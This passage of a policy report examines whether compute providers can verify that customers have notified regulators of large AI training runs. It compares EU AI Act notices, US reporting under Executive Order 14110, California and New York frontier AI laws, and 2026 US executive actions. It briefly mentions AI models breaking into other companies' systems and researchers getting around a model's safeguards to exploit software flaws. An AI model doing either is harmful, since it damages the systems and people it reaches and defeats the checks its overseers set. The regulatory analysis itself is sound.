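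The Commission's General FAQ asks for notice of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", so the duty appears to depend on whether the developer plans to place the model on that market. This seems the better reading. If the exclusion covered every model in training, the words about a threshold that "will be met" would apply to almost nothing, and the preamble's passage about knowing before training ends would make little sense. However, no known Court of Justice judgment addresses the point, and a developer with an unreleased model could reasonably argue that the exclusion covers it.

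According to the General FAQ, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the model runs internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers could probably say that neither condition applies.

A compute provider cannot verify a customer's plans. If a customer says that a model is for research only, or that it will never launch in Europe, the absence of a notice is consistent with full compliance. The provider could ask for that claim in writing, and the claim would be odd coming from a company that has sold every previous model in Europe. But a developer could still decide on a European launch a year after training, and its notice would then be due long after the chips had gone to another customer.

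Older models create a smaller gap. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a customer renting chips to continue training its own older model could argue that the 2027 deadline applies.

### What a compute provider could confirm

Developers must send their notices through EU SEND, an online system for transferring documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the market, and that representative can send the notices instead. EU SEND also handles incident reports and requests for reassessment.

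The European Commission's *EU SEND* page, written for companies in competition cases, describes a system that encrypts messages, uses checksums to detect changes to a file, requires a two-step login and keeps transmissions traceable. A developer could presumably use that trace to show that it sent something on a certain date. But neither page mentions a receipt or a reference number, let alone one that an outsider could look up. A screenshot of a sent message would be easy to forge, and even a genuine one might not show what was in the attachment. The Commission has most of what it needs to issue a reliable receipt, and a signed digital credential would be a modest addition.

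Under Article 52(6), the Commission must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first list and does not prescribe what an entry contains. Web searches in early December 2026 found no Commission page carrying the list. It may exist somewhere less prominent, but a compute provider's sales staff can use it to check a developer only if they can find it.

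The five questions give different answers for a notice and for an entry on the list.

| Question | Notice to the Commission | Entry on the public list |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist before training starts? | Often, but it can lawfully follow by up to two weeks, or longer if the developer could not foresee crossing the threshold | Article 52 sets no date |
| Does it name a company, a model or a run? | A model | A model |
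| Can an outsider see it? | Only if the developer shows it | Yes, apart from confidential details |
| Can it lapse or be withdrawn? | It has no expiry date | The entry should go if the model leaves the class |
| Is the developer legally bound to have it? | Yes, for a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP that is meant for the EU market | No, because publication is the Commission's job |

A notice for each model suits a registration check fairly well. The notice stays relevant when the developer moves to a second compute provider for reinforcement learning, because the model is the same. The developer also can't use last year's notice for this year's model, as long as someone can tell the two apart. That may be hard during training, when a model often has only a code name.

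The Commission cannot punish a developer by withdrawing its status, a penalty Hadfield and colleagues wanted for their registry. When a model leaves the class, the Commission has accepted that it presents no systemic risk. This is good news for the developer, so a compute provider would be wrong to treat a removed entry as a warning.

A model's absence from the list is weak evidence of anything. The model may be below the threshold, too narrow to count as general-purpose, or not intended for Europe. The Commission may have accepted the developer's arguments that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, or may be keeping an unannounced model off the list to protect a trade secret. The list may also be out of date. The developer may have hidden its run, but this is unlikely for most customers.

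An entry on the list also doesn't prove that the developer complied with the notification duty. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a systemic-risk model if it learns that the developer failed to report it, so a model could be on the list because its developer broke the duty. An entry for a finished model also gives a compute provider no information about the next run, which is the one the customer wants the chips for.

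A compute provider could ask the AI Office whether a developer has submitted its notice, but Article 52 gives the provider no right to an answer. The AI Office would need the developer's consent, or a clear legal basis, before confirming a notice about an unreleased model. The developer could give that consent in the compute contract. Its authorised representative could also confirm the notice, but the representative works for the developer, so its confirmation would add little independent assurance.

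It is also unclear how a compute provider would report a suspicion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels the AI Office has opened. The first takes complaints about AI systems, not the models inside them. The second is for companies that build products on general-purpose models, and covers only models already on the EU market. Neither is meant for a compute provider with an unexplained training run on its machines. The third is a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers of AI systems or general-purpose models. An engineer at a cloud company might qualify, but a confidential tip from one employee is a poor substitute for a procedure that the company itself can use.

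### Enforcement since August 2025

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. During that time, the AI Office relied on informal talks. Its code of practice is a voluntary document that explains how to comply, and the AI Office promised to assume good faith if signatories did not carry out everything in it at once.

The results seem to have been mixed. The European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant developers signed the code, and that the AI Office received information from them and held technical discussions with them, but it does not give the number of notices. According to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an official said in March 2026 that some smaller companies had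 been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act makes mandatory. This suggests that a legal duty without penalties was not enough to get full cooperation from the companies that matter most here, though it does not show that any of them failed to send a notice.

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to correct problems. Its strongest option is to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market.

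Article 101 also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Commission's guidelines list failure to notify as a ground for a fine. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed 9 billion euros for Google's parent, Alphabet. For a company with turnover below 500 million euros, the maximum is 15 million euros, which would be serious but perhaps not ruinous for a start-up that has spent tens of millions on a training run.

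These powers are aimed at developers. Christoph does not list any order that would make a cloud company stop supplying chips, and the severest measures concern a model's sale. A developer that never intends to sell in Europe therefore has little to fear from them. For other developers, the threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger reason to notify than a compute provider's request for proof. A check would be more useful for catching developers that have forgotten to notify, or smaller ones that have not realised the duty applies to them.

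The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, within weeks of gaining the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Two days later, the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission had not sent requests to others because it had already been in close contact with them. She did not name the companies.

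Virkkunen described questions about how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. She did not mention unreported training runs, which is understandable after a summer in which AI models broke into other companies' systems. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The public therefore still has no example of the Commission pursuing a missing notice.

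Staffing will limit what the AI Office can do. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Answering compute providers' enquiries would be light work compared with evaluating a model, since even a busy year would probably bring only a few hundred orders large enough to need a check. The office would still need someone to maintain the records and answer quickly, because idle chips are expensive.

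The Commission also has to trust the figure in the notice. In November 2026, Pour Demain and others complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use. If developers attached their compute providers' usage records to the notice, much as Erben and colleagues suggested, the Commission could check a declared 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP against the providers' billing data.

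## Developer reporting under US Executive Order 14110

For about a year, the US government required some AI developers to report on large training runs, including runs they had not yet started. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the requirement in October 2023, and it ended in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made it a permanent rule. The department's draft rule is still worth studying because it handled timing better than the EU's notice does, by tying reports to fixed dates and to developers' plans.

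### What the order required

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential *dual-use foundation models*, but the order itself put no direct duty on developers. A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, and could perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model meets the definition even if safeguards prevent users from using those abilities.

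Companies had to report any ongoing or planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president prepare American industry to support the national defence. One provision lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of an industry's capabilities. The administration used this existing power because Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report their training runs.

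Section 4.2(b) set compute thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own. The last column of the table below converts them into H100s, assuming that each chip can perform 10^15 16-bit operations per second and, for the two kinds of model, 40% utilisation.

| What triggers a report | Interim threshold | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations | 32,000 H100s for 90 days |
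| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | 32 H100s for 90 days |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Peak of 10^20 operations per second, with fast links between machines | 100,000 H100s |

The biological threshold would be nearly useless to a compute provider. Four ordinary servers hold 32 chips, and a provider that does not look at its customers' data cannot tell whether they are training a DNA model or a chatbot, so it would have to ask every small customer what the chips were for.

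A separate duty to report clusters applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one. A cloud company with a large enough cluster therefore had to report its existence, location and total computing power, regardless of who rented it. The order did not require this report to name the tenants, although another part called for rules requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. Cluster reports would also have missed some large runs, because a cluster of 40,000 H100s is well below the threshold but can perform 10^26 operations in about 72 days.

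### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an audience at Stanford University that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model", according to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024). Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the Commerce Department had compelled developers to report.

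Raimondo described a continuing duty to report, but the survey seems to have been closer to a single round of questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the survey a pilot. Regular updates were to come with the permanent rule.

The government never published the names of the questionnaire's recipients. Stanford HAI, which tracked how agencies carried out the order, noted that the department had not said which companies had to comply, and found no further conclusive evidence by the end of May 2024. The journalist Aaron Holmes filed a public-records request, *AI disclosures*, for reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other companies. He sent it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in the same department as BIS, and the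 request's public page shows no company reports. BIS would probably have refused the request, given the confidentiality rules described below.

In a comment to BIS, SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked the bureau to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development, to update its list of benchmarks, and to recognise that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release, so the survey probably asked about all three topics.

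### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reporting. It would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to individuals who were US citizens, permanent residents or located in the country. A foreign company without an American subsidiary could have rented chips in Texas without having to report under this rule.

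A company would have had to email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have had to include everything planned until 15 October. The same dates would have applied to large clusters. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

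Because each notice covered the next six months and notices were due every three months, a run planned at least three months in advance would have appeared in at least one notice before it began. Erben and colleagues place infrastructure planning 3 to 12 months before training, so this would have covered most runs. But a company that decided on a run on 16 October and started it at once could have finished it on a large cluster weeks before its next notice was due on 15 January.

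After receiving the email, BIS would have sent the company detailed questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or answer, and 7 days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that had reported once but had nothing new planned would have had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

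The draft would also count multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, so two companies' totals could not differ by a factor of two merely because they counted differently. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the order's requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It did not specify which number format to assume for a cluster's peak speed.

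All answers would have been confidential under *15 CFR Part 702*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's existing general rules for such surveys. Nobody could publish or disclose them unless a senior official, the under secretary, found that withholding them was contrary to the interest of the national defence. Anyone who wilfully broke this rule faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The same maximum applied to a company or person who wilfully failed to answer, though the fine alone would hardly matter to a firm that could afford a run of this size.

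### Objections to the rule

Most of the industry's complaints were about the effort of reporting. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That is about 333 hours per company, or two weeks of one person's time every quarter. SIIA thought the real figure would be considerably higher and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports.

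For companies of this size, even several times as many hours would be a small burden. An annual schedule would also have let a developer plan, start and finish a run before reporting it, unless the rule separately required notice before each run.

SIIA's security concerns were better founded. It warned against emailing such sensitive information, because an intruder in an inbox could find both the encrypted file and the separate message with its password. It also asked whether BIS would exempt the reports from public-records requests, and wanted a consistent method for counting compute.

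The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) attacked the rule's legal basis, calling for BIS to withdraw it as an abuse of the Defense Production Act. BIS had argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software would depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models would be available, reliable and hard to attack. That is a plausible reason to survey the industry, but it is harder to apply to every risk the order mentions. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes the order as a response to broader "societal harms". The dispute was still unsettled when the order was revoked.

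It was also unclear whether compute was the right trigger. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had pointed out in January that a model could be dangerous without crossing the threshold. This is less of a problem for a compute provider's check, because the provider has little other information before it supplies the chips.

Some groups that campaign on AI risks supported the rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the process as well designed. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended that BIS go further, with fuller reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. The registry would have helped the government compare developers' reports with the chips available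 to them.

### A cloud order in late 2024

Suppose an American developer signs a contract on 20 November 2024 to rent 40,000 H100s for 90 days from 1 February 2025. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in that time, and the developer says it intends to use them for a single training run. The cloud company asks for proof that the developer has told the Commerce Department about the run.

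At that point the rule was still a proposal, so the customer could have answered only the January survey. If it received one, it would have two documents to show. One is the letter BIS sent with the survey, which proves that BIS asked the company for information. The other is the customer's copy of its answers, with a page on which an executive certified that they were complete and correct. Neither document shows that BIS received the answers, and both would date from early 2024, when the customer may not yet have planned this run.

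A newer developer might have had no documents because BIS had never sent it a survey. BIS's rules require a company to respond only if it receives a survey, so the lack of documents would not have been a sign of wrongdoing.

The compute provider could have checked more easily if the rule had already been in force. A customer with settled plans would have reported the run on 15 October, and one that decided in early November would have reported it on 15 January, two weeks before training. In the first case, BIS might well have sent its questions by the time the customer signed the contract. Those questions would have been the best available evidence that the customer had reported, because they would have come from the regulator and gone only to companies that had sent a notice.

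The cloud company would still have had to trust the customer's copy. The proposed rule provided for no receipt or reference number, and BIS's questions would not necessarily have identified the run, so the customer could have shown questions it received after reporting a different one. A copy of the notice would have helped show which run was reported, but the customer would have written that notice itself.

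A compute provider probably could not have confirmed a developer's report by calling BIS. An official who confirmed that a company had reported a run would have risked disclosing confidential information, which was a crime. The rules contain no exception for cases where the company consents. It is unclear from the rules whether the fact that a company has responded to BIS is itself confidential, but a cautious official would have been unlikely to take that risk to help with a cloud contract. The developer could presumably show its own paperwork to anyone, since the ban seems aimed at people who handle the information for the government.

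BIS could also have asked the cloud provider about its large customers and compared the answers with the developers' reports, because under BIS's rules a private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a company from answering a survey. This would have been a stronger check than any the provider could do alone, and it could have helped the government find missing reports. But the provider would still have been supplying chips without knowing whether a report existed.

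### The five questions

| Question | The January 2024 survey | The proposed quarterly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist before training starts? | Only for runs already planned when the company answered | Yes, if the company planned the run at least three months ahead; otherwise the notice could come up to three months after the start |
| Does it name a company, a model or a run? | BIS sent it to companies and did not publish its form | A company's planned runs, but without a standard identifier |
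| Can an outsider see it? | No | No |
| Can it lapse or be withdrawn? | It has no expiry date, but it goes out of date | It needs renewing every quarter; BIS has no power to withdraw it |
| Is the developer legally bound to have it? | Only if BIS sent it the survey | Yes, for an American developer above 10^26 operations |

With quarterly renewal, a cloud provider could have asked under its contract to see each new notice during the run, instead of relying on the one from the day of signing.

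The order applied its threshold of 10^26 operations to the compute used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule applied it to a training run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model would exceed the order's threshold, but neither stage would do so alone. The proposed rule defined training to include both stages but did not say whether they counted as one run. A compute provider that handled only the second stage could not have told whether the customer had to file a notice.

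In another respect, the American test would have been easier to apply than the EU's, because a provider would have needed to know only the customer's nationality and the size of the run. The duty to notify covered any AI model above the threshold, including one that only forecast the weather, and it did not depend on where the developer meant to sell it. BIS could sort out which models mattered when it sent its questions.

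### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Three days later, another order required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. BIS had not completed its rule by then, and *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not finalised. The quarterly notices therefore never became compulsory.

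The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended the instruction to conduct the survey, and there is no public sign that BIS repeated it or announced what it had done with the answers. The companies' answers should still be confidential, because the Defense Production Act and BIS's own rules protect them, not the order. The power to survey companies also comes from the Act, so a later administration could send AI developers a new survey without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force. It would have to change the disclosure rules before compute providers could confirm who had answered.

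## American filings and approvals since 2025

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, states acted first. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety documents, and New York will require them to file with a state office from 1 January 2027. The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation and, for 18 days in June 2026, on an export-control letter that led one developer to withdraw two models. Of these measures, only New York's gives compute providers a public list to check.

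### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

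The compute total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the law has no one-third rule for companies that adapt someone else's model. Read literally, it might treat a company that rents a few dozen chips to fine-tune a very large open model as a frontier developer, and a compute provider could not tell this from the order.

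Most of the duties concern publication. A large frontier developer must keep a safety framework on its website that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a short report before or when it releases a new model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not require the report to state the training compute, the number of chips or who supplied them, so a provider could not match the report to an order.

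Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law.

None of this results in a registration. The developer gets no number, and the law does not require the state to keep a list of covered developers. A provider that wants evidence before supplying chips can at best look for a framework on the customer's website. A framework shows that the company considers itself covered or wants to look responsible, but it gives no information about the run in question.

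A new developer may have no framework. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, earned $20 million last year, and orders 40,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a frontier developer the day it starts training, but not a large one, because the law defines size by revenue rather than capital raised. It does not have to publish anything until it releases the model.

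Another part of SB 53 may prove more useful to providers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether people other than the developer can verify it. Providers face this second problem when they try to interpret an order. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

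### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly the same as California's, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, and the duties to publish are similar. The important difference for a registration check is that New York requires a filing that California does not.

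Under section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), from 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers must also pay a share of the law's administrative costs. They file the statement with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers.

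The statement mostly identifies the developer. It gives every name under which the company does business, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, as well as recent former owners. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

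The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. This makes the filing a registration as this report uses the term, and the statute uses that word once. It is not a licence, because the office has no stated power to refuse a complete statement or to withdraw one. The statute does not mention a registration number or require the list to show when each filing expires, though the office could add both by rule.

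The word "develop" suggests that the filing must exist before training starts. The same law also counts a developer that has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model as a frontier developer. A developer would therefore have a weak argument that, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, none exists until the run passes that threshold, around day 72 of 90 with 40,000 H100s. A cautious developer will file before it starts training. Section 1428 also has no exception for runs already under way, so a large developer training in New York over the New Year would need a filing from 1 January.

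The requirement of a link to New York leaves a bigger gap. A company that trains a model in Texas, with no staff in New York and no users yet, could argue that nobody is developing or operating that model in the state. But if New Yorkers already use one of its older frontier models, it needs a filing for that model, and the filing covers the whole company. Nearly all the leading developers will therefore have to be on the list, but newcomers may not have to be.

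A provider might use the list like this. In February 2027, it receives the same order for 40,000 H100s and looks for the customer's name. If the name is there, the provider knows that the company has told New York who it is. It does not learn whether the company has told anyone about this run. If the name is missing, the customer could have a lawful explanation:

- its revenue was too low last year;
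- it has no connection with New York;
- it is going to train several smaller models;
- it filed under the name of a parent company.

The provider can check the last of these in public records, and perhaps the first too if the customer is a listed company. It has to ask about the other two.

The revenue test can also make a filing necessary in the middle of a run. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would become a large developer on 1 January 2028. If it began a run in November 2027, it could train for weeks without a filing and then need one on that date. The compute provider would have to ask again in January to find out.

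The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the costs. The daily penalty comes to $90,000 for a 90-day run and $365,000 for a full year, and even the full-year figure is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to submit a required document, which probably includes this statement. Because these sums are small, the stronger incentive to file may be that the list is public, so journalists, investors and compute providers can see who is missing.

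The law puts no express duty on compute providers, but its penalty is loosely worded. It applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates such a model without the required filing, and a company that hosts a model on its machines in New York could be said to operate it. The better reading is that only large frontier developers can break the rule, because only they have to file. Still, checking the list takes a minute, and a provider with data centres in New York has some reason to do it.

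Illinois also has a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

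The first is a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access and that the government helps choose.

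A compute provider can do very little with this framework. The old order's threshold was a number of operations, but the new one is a secret level of hacking skill, which a provider cannot estimate from a customer's request for chips. The new order also disclaims any intention to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that stays out of the framework breaks no rule.

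The administration finished the framework in early August. The White House does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios' source said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who is allowed to see it.

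### The export-control directive

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary measures and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for particular items. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

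Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. It ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

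For those 18 days, the United States had something close to a licence for AI models, but it applied only to finished models, not to training. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A company renting chips to Anthropic would have learned of it from Anthropic or the news.

The directive may also matter to cloud companies because, as Mayer Brown points out, it treated remote access to a model as an export. This departed from BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which had treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code changed hands. On a broad reading of the directive, even the work of foreign employees who maintain AI infrastructure could need a licence.

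Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled items, including advanced AI chips. The bill could lead to licences for renting chips to some foreign customers. As with a registration check, a provider would need the licence before supplying compute, but the licence would probably depend on who the customer is and where it is based, not on whether it had reported its training run.

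### Why critics call this licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Apart from the directive, the main evidence is what happened to OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed this at the government's request. On 8 July, a news outlet reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. So within a month, the government had taken one company's models off the market and decided when another company could sell its own.

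The Center for American Progress is on the left, but a think tank on the right has made the same complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June order as involuntary preapproval in disguise, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

An article on Just Security argued, however, that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute, and predicted that the courts would stop any attempt. The directive did cite the Export Control Reform Act, but Mayer Brown calls this use of the statute novel. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to strike down the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Because the department withdrew the directive so soon, the courts may never settle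 the question.

The critics seem right about how releases worked that summer. After Anthropic lost two products overnight, another developer could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, an application and a written approval, and this one has none of these in public. If a compute provider had asked OpenAI in July to prove that the government had cleared GPT-5.6, the best public evidence would have been a news story about a model that had already been trained.

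Tech Policy Press suggests a partial remedy: officials would keep the benchmarks classified but publish a computing or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face a review. If the screen were an amount of compute, a provider could also check orders against it.

### The five questions

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act filing | June 2026 framework | June 2026 export licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
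| Does it exist before training starts? | The safety framework may; the report on a model can wait until release | Yes, if the developer is already large and the work has a link to New York | No, because officials need a model to test | No |
| Does it name a company, a model or a run? | The framework names a company, the report a model | A company | A model | Two models from one company |
| Can an outsider see it? | Yes, on the developer's website, but there is no state list | Yes, on a public list | No | No, though Anthropic announced the requirement |
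| Can it lapse or be withdrawn? | The developer must keep the framework up to date | It needs renewing every two years | Unpublished | The requirement ended after 18 days |
| Is the developer legally bound to have it? | Yes for the report; for the framework, only with revenue above $500 million | Only with revenue above $500 million and a link to New York | No | Only Anthropic, from 12 to 30 June |

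No column has a status that names a training run. BIS's proposed quarterly notices, though confidential, would have come closer.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The duties described in the comparison fall on developers, and it does not mention compute providers.

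Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act is known to have included registration. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that members of both parties introduced it on 23 July and it went to two House committees. The registration duty in the introduced version could have created a national list similar to New York's. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, a thousand times New York's daily figure. The bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a developer when a catastrophe seemed imminent. A provider would want to know about such an order immediately, since it could come during a training run.

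Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would verify developers' work, and the government would not test models. Hashim and colleagues do not mention whether the new version keeps the registration duty.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would come too late for a compute provider to check, because a new model could not have it when the developer orders the chips. The provider could instead ask about the customer's earlier models, which would at least show whether the customer had followed the rules before.

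The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. This would close a gap in rules that apply only at release, because developers now use some of their strongest models internally for months. The tests would still come after all or most of the training.

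Under one clause in the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, could require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input. If the centre limited a developer to 10^27 operations for its next model and told the developer's compute providers, they could compare each order with the limit. This would be a stricter and more informative check than asking whether the developer had registered, although several providers serving one developer would again have to pool their totals. The account by Hashim and colleagues gives no indication that the draft requires the centre to tell providers about the limit.

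External auditors may provide another kind of evidence sooner. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A provider could ask a customer for the auditor's name and, with the customer's consent, ask the auditor whether it knows about the planned run. An auditor that the developer pays is less independent than a regulator, but it can at least respond to a provider's questions.

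Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the president signed it on 1 January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so New York could keep its list whichever passed.

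## China's algorithm filing and its checks by hosting companies

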